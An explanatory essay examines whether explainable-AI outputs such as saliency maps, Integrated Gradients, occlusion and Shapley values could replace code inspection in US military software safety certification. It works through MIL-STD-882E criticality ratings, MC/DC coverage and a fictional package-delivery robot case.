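# Explainable AI outputs as a substitute for code review in military safety certification

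## Why a trained network leaves safety reviewers without code to read

Before a US weapon reaches its users, safety reviewers want evidence that its software will not harm anyone it shouldn't. For the most dangerous functions, part of that evidence comes from code inspection, in which people and tools analyse the source code to show that it does what its requirements say and nothing else. A neural network, the kind of program now standard for recognising things in images, has source code too, but that code does not state how the network makes its decisions. One proposal is to give reviewers explanations of those decisions instead, using explainable AI, a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain in terms people can understand why a model gave the answer it did.

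### The boards and the evidence they receive

In a weapon safety review, a board from outside the programme building a weapon examines the evidence that the weapon is safe to store, carry and fire. The Navy has the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, the Army has the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board, and the Air Force has the Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board and a separate board for directed-energy weapons, such as high-powered lasers. When two or more services will use a weapon, their boards review it together under the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014), a manual whose definition of "weapon" includes safety-critical software.

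The Air Force and Navy created their safety boards in response to explosions, not software. The Air Force set up the forerunner of its board in September 1965, four months after a disaster at Bien Hoa air base in Vietnam, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board* (2023). The Navy's board dates from 1968 and followed accidents aboard aircraft carriers, according to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity's *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005). In the worst of those accidents, on 29 July 1967, a rocket fired by mistake across a crowded flight deck, and 134 people died. Soto, a Navy fuze engineer, told a 2011 conference that two teams had each bypassed a safety device, assuming the other device would still work. Either shortcut alone might have been harmless, and part of a board's job is to look at both together.

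The members know ordnance. In 2005 the Navy board drew its members from the sea and air systems commands, the Marine Corps, the fleet, the bomb disposal technicians, the Naval Safety Center and the Navy's environmental health centre. Fourteen commands vote on the Air Force board, and the qualifications that the Department of the Air Force lists for their representatives concern munitions, operations and safety policy, not software. The boards rely on specialists for software. The Navy board began setting up technical panels in the late 1980s, and one of them, the Software System Safety Technical Review Panel, deals with the analysis and testing of what Soto calls "safety-critical software, firmware, and software-like devices". *Effective Programmatic Software Safety Strategy for US Navy Gun System Acquisition Programs* describes how the panel looks at a gun programme's software safety practices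 from the early stages of acquisition. For weapons that several services share, the services' software panels meet as the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities.

A programme that wants a joint review meeting submits a safety data package at least 45 days beforehand. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) lists the contents: a description of the weapon and its whole working cycle from storage to target, with every safety-critical function in sequence; the hazard analyses and the measures against each hazard; the test results; and a count of hazards by level of risk. The guide calls for little on software: a brief description of what it does, the version number, logic diagrams where the software is safety-critical, and the software reviewers' open findings. It does not call for the source code. The board therefore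 relies for code inspection on specialists who have dealt with the code or with analyses of it, and any substitute would have to satisfy those specialists first.

The programme manager has about two hours to present to the boards, which issue draft written findings the same day. The boards do not accept risk. If a finding stays open, the programme can take the remaining risk to an official with the authority to accept it. In the Navy in 2005, that was an assistant secretary for a high risk, a programme executive officer for a serious one, and the programme manager for anything lower. A weapon that relies on explanations can therefore still reach the fleet, whether or not they are good evidence about its software, if a senior enough official accepts the risk.

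### Two robots and a package

In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) tried to analyse a fictional system to find out where this process fails when the software is a trained network. They took the system's parts from real naval research projects. All three worked at Navy warfare centres, and the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the office that supplies the Navy board's chair, funded the work.

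Two identical robots must deliver two packages to one person at the same moment. Pickup trucks carry the robots part of the way, and the robots then walk, following satellite-navigation waypoints from a mission planner. When each robot comes within a set distance of the recipient, a switch hands navigation over to an image network, which identifies him by his side profile in colour and infrared and steers the robot to him. It may be raining, and other people are nearby, some of whom look much like the recipient from the side. The packages are hazardous, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap, the worst category. Timing also affects safety, because the recipient will not wait for a late second package and the second robot might then give it to someone else. Nagy and colleagues call the image network a "seeker", presumably after the part of a guided munition that finds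 the target.

The plan was to train the seeker mostly on synthetic pictures, with computer-generated profiles, rain, houses and lighting. Some photographs of recipients were real, but the clutter around them was synthetic. A reviewer might worry that the network would learn some quirk in how the simulator draws a man against a wall instead of the shape of his face. A network that learned either would score well on more pictures from the same simulator.

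The early part of the safety analysis went smoothly because the standard method for rating how dangerous a function is, and how much control the software has over it, works the same with or without a neural network. But a function that can cause a catastrophe and that software alone controls falls into the most demanding class, where the required tasks include analysis of the code. Nagy and colleagues judged that completing those tasks would likely be impossible for a learned component. One question the Navy's safety office contributed to the project was what code analysis could mean when "even the developer has limited understanding" of how the network works.

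Their main advice was to avoid the situation: use ordinary code if it will do the job, and otherwise arrange for a person or a conventional device to be able to check the network, so that the function drops into a less demanding class. That is sensible, but it leaves the seeker as unreadable as before. The paper also contains no findings about the seeker's behaviour, because the team was still building the system when they published. For their worked subsystem analysis, they used a much simpler learned component in the mission planner, a naive Bayes classifier (a method that combines a separate probability for each input) with 17 inputs and five possible answers. They chose it so that the algorithm's complexity would not complicate the analysis. A person could print out and read that classifier's probabilities, so the seeker is hard to review because of the kind of model it is, and not merely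 because it learned from data.

### What training leaves behind

Suppose a programmer wrote the code for handing over the package so that the gripper opens only if the recipient is less than two metres away and his identity code matches. A reviewer could find both conditions in a line or two of source code, compare them with the requirement, and search the rest of the program for any other way of opening the gripper.

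A neural network reaches its answer by arithmetic on a large collection of numbers, its weights. A picture enters as a list of brightness values, $x$. Each layer of the network multiplies what it receives by a table of weights $W$, adds a further list of weights $b$, and applies some simple fixed function $f$, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero:

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

The result, $h$, goes to the next layer, and the last layer gives a score for each possible answer, such as 0.97 for "recipient" and 0.03 for "someone else". Image networks like the seeker use the same arithmetic, but they are usually convolutional, meaning that many layers slide the same small grid of weights across the whole picture and so can detect a pattern wherever it appears.

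At the start the weights are random and the scores are worthless. To train the network, a developer runs it on pictures whose right answers are known and measures how wrong the scores are with a formula, the loss $L$. The training program then works out, for every weight $w$, which way it would have to move for the loss to fall, and moves it a small step of size $\eta$ in that direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

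It repeats this, often for many thousands of steps. No one ever writes down what the recipient looks like. If training goes well, the weights end up encoding something that serves as a description of him.

"The code" of such a system can mean the training code, the inference code or the weights. The training code loads the pictures, computes the loss and adjusts the weights. The inference code runs on the robot, where it loads the finished weights and does the multiplications. Both are ordinary software, and reviewers can inspect them as such. They should, because even a good network can give wrong results if the inference code reads the colour channels in the wrong order. The weights are a file of numbers. A single layer that connects a picture of 100 by 100 pixels to 200 units has two million of them.

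The decision rules are in the weights file. If a developer takes a robot whose network recognises one man and replaces its weights with those of a network trained on another, the robot will walk up to a different person. The inference code has not changed, and everything a reviewer had established about it is still true. Training code has the same limitation, since it produces a different network from different pictures, and a different random start will generally lead to different weights even with the same pictures. Nagy and colleagues use a similar question as one of their tests for whether a function needs special treatment: "Could another developer create a different set of statistics under the same conditions?"

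A reviewer can print every weight and follow every calculation the network performs on a picture. This makes the network more open to inspection than a commercial software library that arrives without its source code. But the reviewer learns only that these two million numbers turned this picture into 0.97, and no one can check that against a requirement like "never hand the package to a bystander".

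Nagy and colleagues accept that reviewers could in theory try every input for some designs instead of reading code, but consider this impractical for nearly all of them. For example, there are $256^{10000}$ possible greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

### Explanations in place of code

Explainable AI tools offer another way to examine the weights. They produce several kinds of results, here called explanation outputs. A saliency map scores each part of a picture by its supposed importance to the answer, so it might highlight the recipient's jaw or the wall behind him. Explanation by example shows the picture alongside training pictures that the network treats as similar or that most influenced its answer. Rule extraction fits a simpler, readable model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the network's answers. Other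 methods look for recognisable concepts, such as a beard or a hat, in the numbers that pass between the layers. Some systems generate a sentence or two of reasons in plain English.

Most explainable AI outputs are post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes for a finished model. These explanations may differ from what the model computes, and how closely the two agree is called faithfulness. Source code has little or no comparable problem, because the compiler builds the running program from the same text the reviewer reads.

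The military provided much of the early funding for this work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, drew up its Explainable AI programme in 2015, started the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021. The programme aimed to produce models that people could understand better without a large loss of accuracy, and to enable users to understand the resulting systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them well. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation.

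DARPA backed three technical strategies. Under "deep explanation", researchers altered the networks or their training to make the internal features easier to explain, or trained a second network to produce the explanations. Under "interpretable models", they used kinds of model whose structure a person can follow. Under "model induction", they varied a finished model's inputs and watched its outputs, without looking inside it, to infer a readable model that behaves in roughly the same way. Only interpretable models would give the review boards a real substitute for readable code, because the model they read would be the one that runs on the robot. The other two strategies keep the original network and add an explanation of it.

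DARPA also designed its programme for users whose task differs from a safety reviewer's. Its two problem areas were an analyst sifting through data with a machine's help and an operator in charge of an autonomous vehicle, and it tested explanations on users of that sort. An operator has one decision in front of him and some chance of stopping it. If the map on his screen highlights a stranger's coat instead of the recipient's face, he can halt the robot, so that explanation is useful even if other maps are misleading. The reviewer works months before the first delivery. She has to judge all the decisions the network will ever make, including those in weather and streets that nobody has photographed yet, and she will not be there when it makes them. Fifty maps that all highlight the right face would reassure an operator about those fifty deliveries, but it is much less clear what the reviewer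 can infer from them about the next one.

Safety reviewers can also use AI to inspect code. Language models now search ordinary source code for defects, and a programme might well use one on its training or inference code. This kind of inspection has its own questions of reliability, and it requires code in which the rules are written, so it does not help reviewers inspect a file of weights.

Suppose the robots' developers give the software panel explanation outputs for the seeker instead of an analysis of its code. For each conclusion the panel could draw about hand-written software by inspecting the code, can it draw the same conclusion about the network from the explanations?

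## What code inspection establishes

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety (2012), requires programmes to rate each software function by the harm it could cause and by how much control the software has over it. The rating determines how closely a weapon's code must be examined, because it sets the analysis and testing each function needs, known as its level of rigor (LOR). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists an amended edition from September 2023 as current, but the ratings below come from the 2012 text.

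### Harm, control and the index

Engineers usually express risk as a combination of severity and probability. For a valve or a spring, they can estimate the probability from records of past failures. The Department does not accept such estimates for software, because developers write most programs for one particular application and no such records exist. Instead of probability, it uses the degree of control the software has.

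Severity has four categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, cause a permanent total disability, do serious and irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and negligible mishaps cause lesser injuries and losses.

The software control category (SCC) runs from 1 to 5:

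- In category 1, autonomous, the software controls potentially dangerous hardware and nothing else can reliably step in to prevent a mishap.
- In category 2, semi-autonomous, the software has control but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on at once.
- In category 3, redundant fault tolerant, the software issues a command that a person or another device must complete, and each hazard has several independent safeguards.
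- In category 4, influential, the software gives an operator safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- In category 5, the software has no effect on safety.

Severity and control category together give the software criticality index (SwCI), on which 1 is the most demanding value:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
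| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 5 the programme does not have to do any safety analysis. At index 4 it must run safety-specific tests. At index 3 it must test more thoroughly and analyse the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds design analysis, and index 1 adds code analysis. Only three of the twenty combinations in the table therefore require code analysis. The delivery robots' image network belongs in the top left cell.

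An index of 1 means that the programme has to put more effort into the software, not that the software is unacceptable. But if the programme does not specify or complete a required task, it must record a risk level set by the index: high for 1, serious for 2, medium for 3 and low for 4. The programme manager then decides, in writing, whether to pay for the missing work or to seek formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the weapon's users must also agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

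The recorded risk level depends on the index and on whether the programme has done the tasks, not on how well the software performs. A network that passed every test would still be recorded as high risk if nobody had analysed its code. A developer who submits saliency maps for the seeker is in effect asking the reviewers to accept them as that analysis.

### The tasks behind the rating

MIL-STD-882E names the kinds of analysis in a line each and leaves the detail to other documents. The most specific of these is the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide whose appendix lists tasks for each phase of development and marks the levels of rigor at which each one applies. These are its main design, code and test tasks, shortened and grouped by level:

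| Levels | Design | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Trace safety requirements to the architecture; add requirements that counter the causes of hazards | Label safety-significant code; run unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) and review the results | Review each test case for safety; test failure modes; review the results |
| 1 to 3 | Compare the design with safety design standards; add requirements for detecting faults and reaching a safe state | Trace code to safety requirements in the design; hold an acceptance review | Run every statement at least once; show that errors cannot lead to a hazard; retest updated functions in full |
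| 1 and 2 | Separate critical functions from less critical ones; analyse interfaces; check behaviour under heavy load | No further tasks | Reach condition/decision coverage; trace every safety requirement to a test; try abnormal inputs; validate simulations against real hardware and data |
| 1 only | Follow every path through each safety function and look for dead code and unwanted entry or exit points; verify that every variable and statement has a predefined behaviour | Walk through and analyse safety-critical code in detail; inspect code for contributions to faults | Reach modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) |

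A programme can carry out much of this on a learned component. It can trace the requirement that bystanders never receive a package to a set of test pictures, and it can test the component on pictures taken in fog or with a dirty lens. Validating simulations against real data would be especially valuable for a network trained mostly on synthetic pictures. The five tasks that apply only at level 1 are harder to transfer, because each assumes that the function's logic is written in the code. Tracing code to safety requirements, which starts at level 3, makes the same assumption.

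For level 1 software, the guide also describes how to do a code-level safety analysis. Analysts choose the functions to examine, find the modules that implement them, and set objectives such as checking complicated logic or fault handling. Reviewers must then check whether the programmers interpreted the requirements correctly, whether everything happens in the right order and on time, and whether the code accounts for abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. They must also check for dead code or "unintended functionality", and whether corrupted data can lead to a wrong decision. The analysts record every defect and send it back to the developers.

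The buyer and the developer may adapt the task table to their programme. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities recommend changing the levels at which a task applies, and rewording a task only as a last resort. Any change needs a documented reason and the buyer's approval. A programme could therefore propose replacing "perform detailed code walkthroughs" with "review explanation outputs", but it would have to show that the new task serves the same purpose.

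### Four tests for an interlock

MC/DC is the most technical of the tasks reserved for level 1. It measures how thoroughly tests have exercised the decisions in a program, and testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Take an interlock that allows a weapon to release its payload only if the weapon has launched, has separated from the aircraft and has not received an abort command:

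$$\text{release} = \text{launched} \land \text{separated} \land \lnot\,\text{aborted}$$

Three conditions that can each be true or false give $2^3 = 8$ combinations. MC/DC needs only four of them:

| Test | Launched | Separated | Aborted | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | release |
| B | no | yes | no | hold |
| C | yes | no | no | hold |
| D | yes | yes | yes | hold |

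Tests A and B differ only in whether the weapon has launched, and their results differ, so that condition affects the result by itself. Comparing A with C shows the same for separation, and comparing A with D shows it for the abort command. A chain of $n$ conditions joined by "and" needs $n + 1$ tests instead of $2^n$, so ten conditions need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

The weaker measures in the task table would miss some dangerous mistakes. Test A alone may be enough to run every statement. Condition/decision coverage requires each condition, and the decision as a whole, to come out both true and false at least once. Test A and one other test achieve this, if in the other test the weapon has not launched, has not separated and has received an abort command. If the programmer mistakenly wrote "launched and (separated or not aborted)", both tests would still pass. Test C would fail, because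 the faulty code would release the payload while the weapon was still attached to the aircraft.

MC/DC also does not reveal a missing condition. If the programmer forgot the abort condition, the code would contain only two conditions, and three tests would cover them fully without testing an abort. Separate tasks trace each safety requirement to code and to a test to catch such omissions.

### The same measure on a neural network

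The inference code that runs a network contains very few decisions. It mostly loops through multiplications and additions, and in the most common design it replaces each negative total with zero. Apart from checks for problems such as missing files, the only decisions are whether the loop has finished and whether the total is negative. A single picture will almost certainly produce both outcomes of each, so it can achieve full MC/DC outside those checks, even if the network has random weights and has never been trained.

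The picture determines which of the network's units are "on", with a positive total, and which are "off", at zero. A network with 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ on/off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Within one pattern, each of the network's raw scores is a weighted sum of the brightness values plus a constant. Each pattern therefore has its own formula for deciding who the recipient is, and no test campaign could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

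MC/DC spares testers from trying every combination of conditions, and researchers have looked for a similar measure for neural networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input switches on. High coverage turned out to be too easy to achieve. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that a few dozen randomly chosen pictures of handwritten digits could switch on nearly every unit of a small network.

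Sun and colleagues, some of whom worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, designed a closer equivalent of MC/DC. They treated the units in one layer as conditions and each unit in the next layer as a decision. To cover a pair of units, a tester needs two inputs such that changing from one to the other switches both the condition unit and the decision unit, but no other unit in the condition unit's layer. Two neighbouring layers of 100 units each have 10,000 such pairs, which is a lot to test but feasible for a computer.

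Higher neuron coverage does not seem to make tests better, however. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, took algorithms that search for small input changes that make a network fail, and modified them to also raise neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, their inputs looked less natural, and the network's answers were skewed towards particular classes.

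That experiment concerned neuron coverage, not the version modelled on MC/DC, but there is reason to expect problems with both. In the interlock, each condition has a meaning, and the requirement determines what should happen when it changes. If unit 47 of a network switches off and unit 112 switches on between two pictures, the tester has no requirement to judge that change against. Ordinary coverage also exposes code that no test has run, which could contain a fault. In a network, almost all the weights take part in almost every answer, so there is hardly anything unrun to expose. The test tasks in the 2018 Joint Services guide include no coverage measure designed for networks.

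### The argument that the top level is out of reach

Nagy and colleagues judged the top-level tasks likely impossible for a learned component in comparison with ordinary software. They argue that code review and MC/DC help give a rigorous understanding of what ordinary software will do in a given situation. Current methods cannot give the same understanding of a trained system, and the real world produces rare situations that no one predicted.

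Whether the review tasks are possible for a learned function depends on what counts as the code. If it means the inference code, reviewers could read it line by line, trace it to a requirement such as "multiply the input by the weights", and reach full MC/DC with a few images. They could then complete every task without learning anything about whom the robot will approach. On a literal reading, the tasks are therefore possible but useless for a learned function. That is arguably worse than being impossible, because an unfinished task is recorded as a high risk, while a completed task that reveals nothing might not be.

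The difficulty also arises at levels 2 and 3, although the paper might suggest that it begins only at index 1. In the 2018 guide, tracing code to safety requirements already applies at those levels. Lowering a function's control category, the remedy Nagy and colleagues prefer, would remove the need for detailed walkthroughs but not for this tracing.

They also began to draft replacement tasks. For corrupted inputs, reviewers would check whether a damaged message from another subsystem calls for extra training data, whether the developers can obtain enough of it, and whether it will resemble the real damage. In other tasks, they would check how the developers gathered and organised the training data, and whether the data match what the component will receive in use. Reviewers can get useful answers to all of these questions, but the answers are about how the network was developed. A developer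 could answer every question well and still have a network that relies on the wrong feature, such as recognising the recipient by his coat.

In slides for the same 2021 talk, the three engineers say that a learned component, unlike traditional code, is comparable to a person learning a job. Both need the right training, and both can be expected to succeed only "most of the time". Managers certify people on that basis, after training and examinations, but for code in the top class the guide requires analysis of every path through a safety function. Nagy and colleagues allow that new analysis techniques might change this requirement, and explanations are one candidate.

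### Five things to ask of a substitute

Any such technique needs something to be measured against. The guide's tasks and questions, applied to the interlock, suggest five things that readable code gives a reviewer:

1. **Statements about whole classes of input.** From one line of code, a reviewer can conclude that this part of the program will never permit a release after an abort, at any speed or altitude, including those that nobody tested. A test result is a fact about one input, and anything it suggests about other inputs is an inference.
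2. **Traceability to requirements.** A reviewer can follow a hazard to the requirement that counters it, to the lines that carry it out and to the test that checks them. She can also go the other way, and ask why a piece of code is there if it serves no requirement.
3. **A search for unintended functions.** The reviewer can look for every place in the program that could open the release mechanism. If she finds three and the design mentions two, she has found something important without having to guess which input would trigger it.
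4. **Repeatable results.** A second reviewer can take the same text and check the first one's reasoning step by step. Analysis tools, run again with the same settings, should report the same defects.
5. **A direct link to what executes.** Compilers have faults of their own, which is one reason to test the finished program as well, but the reviewer does not have to wonder whether the source code is merely a plausible account of it.

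The guide's questions for reviewers cover the first three fairly directly. They do not cover whether repeating the analysis would give the same result or whether the text under review describes the program on the weapon, presumably because code reviewers can largely assume both. Reviewers of explanation outputs cannot make these assumptions, because the procedures that produce the outputs may have random steps or adjustable settings, and the outputs may not faithfully describe the program.

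A substitute can be useful without meeting all five. Every level of rigor from 1 to 4 requires testing, even though testing does poorly on class-wide statements and unintended functions. At the top level, however, testing supplements code analysis rather than replacing it, so an explanation offered as a replacement for that analysis must establish what testing cannot.

### What inspection misses

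Code inspection does not deliver all of this reliably. Boehm and Basili (2001) reviewed the published evidence in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* and concluded that peer reviews catch about 60 per cent of defects, with individual studies ranging from 31 to 93 per cent. In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, Myers (1978) gave experienced programmers a short program with 15 known errors, and the teams that inspected the code found fewer than six on average. He also found large differences between individuals, so inspection too has limited repeatability. Two reviewers may well find different defects, though each can confirm what the other has found.

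Inspection still compares well with the alternatives. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987), programmers looked for faults by reading code or by one of two testing methods, and the professionals found the most by reading. These experiments are old and used small programs, and none measured a weapon programme with modern analysis tools and several rounds of review. Such a programme probably does better, but the figures give no reason to think it finds every fault.

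Code inspection cannot find some faults. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities name ambiguous, incorrect or missing requirements as the primary cause of software defects. A reviewer who compares the interlock with its requirement will approve it even if the requirement is missing a fourth condition. She also assumes that the separation sensor works. The Department of Defense therefore claims only that completing the tasks increases confidence in the software and reduces the number of things in it that could contribute to a hazard.

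Missing some faults is therefore not a good enough reason to reject explanations. If reviewers who used them found six in ten of a network's dangerous behaviors, they would do about as well as code reviewers do with defects. Myers could count the errors his programmers missed because he knew how many the program contained. Researchers can run a similar test on a network by training it to rely on a cue they chose and checking whether the explanations reveal it.

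## How saliency maps are computed and why they disagree

Saliency maps usually appear as a layer of colour over a picture, marking the parts that mattered to the network's answer. Methods differ in what they count as mattering. It could mean that a small change to a part would alter the answer, or that the network would have answered differently without that part. Two methods can therefore produce opposite maps for the same network and picture without either containing an error.

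### Maps from gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient calculation from training to a finished network, but held the weights still and varied the picture. The analyst supplies a picture $x_0$ and chooses an answer to explain, such as "recipient". Near that picture, the network's score $S$ for the answer is roughly a weighted sum of the brightness values:

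$$S(x) \approx w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

If a pixel's weight is large, a slight change in its brightness changes the score a lot. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the minus signs and kept only the largest weight among each pixel's colour channels. The method takes one backward pass through the network and leaves the analyst few choices. However, the map doesn't show whether colour or infrared drove the seeker's score, which a reviewer of the delivery robots might want to know.

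In a network that replaces negative totals with zero, the weighted sum is exact as long as the change to the picture is too small to switch any unit on or off. The map therefore describes the formula for only one of the network's vast number of on/off patterns.

A plain gradient can also be zero for an input that decides the answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

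$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient method gives $x$ no importance, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. The same thing can happen when the seeker's score for the recipient is already near its maximum. Small changes to his face no longer change the score, so the face fades from the saliency map.

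Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of content, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the line in the example runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the difference between $f(2)$ and $f(0)$. The scores always add up to this difference, however many inputs there are. For a real network, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

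The gradient of 0 and the Integrated Gradients result of 1 are both correct. The gradient measures whether a small change to the current value of $x$ would change the output, and Integrated Gradients measures how much of the output's difference from the baseline output is due to $x$. But the Integrated Gradients result depends on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of 1, where the output has already reached its maximum, it would also be 0.

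Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline for images. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a black pixel scores zero however heavily the network relies on it. If the seeker recognised the recipient by his black coat, the map would not show the coat. In an infrared image, where dark pixels usually mean cold surfaces, a black baseline represents a uniformly cold scene rather than an absence of content.

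Sundararajan and colleagues listed properties that any reasonable method should have and argued mathematically that, within a broad family of methods, only their own, Integrated Gradients, had them all. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it derives the method again from different sets of properties. Such proofs may be a reason to prefer the method, but the analyst still has to choose a baseline.

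Grad-CAM uses gradients further inside the network. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, which record where in the picture various patterns turned up. The analyst picks a layer, usually the last convolutional one. For each of its feature maps $A^k$, the program averages the gradient of the score over the grid's $Z$ cells to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

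$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The result is coarse. In one widely used network that takes 224-by-224-pixel pictures, the last grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) points out that enlarging such a grid can spread similar scores over large areas. If the recipient is far from the camera, one cell might cover his face, his collar and the wall behind him.

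### Maps from covering parts of the picture

Other methods need no access to the weights. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of a picture and watched how the network's output changed, a method now known as occlusion. The analyst slides a grey square across the picture and records the drop in score at each position $P$:

$$R_P = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } P \text{ covered})$$

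To compute an occlusion map, an analyst covers part of a picture with a square, runs the network, then moves the square and repeats. She chooses the square's size, how far it moves each time and what to fill it with. If a square 64 pixels wide moves 8 pixels at a time, a picture 224 pixels wide and high needs $21 \times 21 = 441$ runs of the network.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, described a method that covers many parts at once, which they developed with some funding from DARPA's Explainable AI programme. The program switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. It multiplies the picture by this mask, which darkens the parts that are off, and runs the network on the result. After $N$ masks $m_1, \dots, m_N$, the importance of pixel $i$ is

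$$M_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m_i]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S(x \odot m_n)\, m_{n,i}$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $\mathbb{E}[m_i]$ is the average mask value at that pixel. This is roughly the average score of the pictures in which the pixel stayed visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. The grid has $2^{49}$ possible settings, and they attribute the background noise in some of their maps partly to using so small a sample.

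LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a surrogate model around a single picture. The program divides the picture into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and greys out random sets of them. Let $z_i$ be 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. The program looks for the numbers $\phi_i$ with which a simple sum best predicts the network's scores:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(S(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2$$

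The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to pictures with few grey patches, and a further rule favours sums that use few patches. The $\phi_i$ are the scores on the map. The analyst chooses how to divide the picture, what to fill the patches with, how many samples to take and how quickly $\pi(z)$ falls as more patches turn grey.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the patches are the members and the network's score is the winnings. Imagine uncovering the patches one at a time, and crediting each with the change in score when it appears. A patch's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order:

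$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ patches, and $v(T)$ is the score when only the patches in $T$ are visible. An exact calculation needs $2^n$ of these scores. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider this generally infeasible for more than 20 features. A common approximation, KernelSHAP, samples sets of patches and fits the same kind of sum as LIME, but with $\pi(z)$ chosen so that the result approaches the Shapley values.

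The analyst must also choose what replaces each hidden patch. She can use material from other pictures whether or not it fits, or only material that could plausibly appear beside the visible patches. Sarpong and Commey note that these choices give the same values only if the features vary independently, which the parts of a human figure do not. If she ignores the fit, she may put a bystander's head on the recipient's shoulders and score the network on an image of a person who could not exist.

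### A face and a coat

Suppose the seeker's score depended on only two patches, the recipient's face and his coat. Let $a$ be 1 if the face is visible and 0 if it is covered, and define $b$ the same way for the coat. If either patch is enough to identify him, the score is $f(a,b) = \max(a,b)$. The picture shows both patches, so the input is $(1,1)$, and the baseline covers both, so it is $(0,0)$.

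If an analyst covers either the face or the coat, the score stays at 1 because the other is still visible. Occlusion therefore gives 0 to both. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can appear. Whichever appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

Both results are correct by their own definitions. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one part from this picture, which is zero here. Shapley values divide the score among the parts that can produce it. A reviewer has to know which measure she is looking at. If she took the zeros to mean that the network ignored the coat, she would approve a robot that hands the package to anyone wearing a similar coat.

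The Shapley values would not show whether a network would accept a stranger in the right coat either. Suppose another network required both the face and the coat, so that its score was $\min(a,b)$. It would refuse the stranger. But the patch added first would contribute nothing and the second would get all the credit, so averaging over both orders would again give each patch a Shapley value of 0.5.

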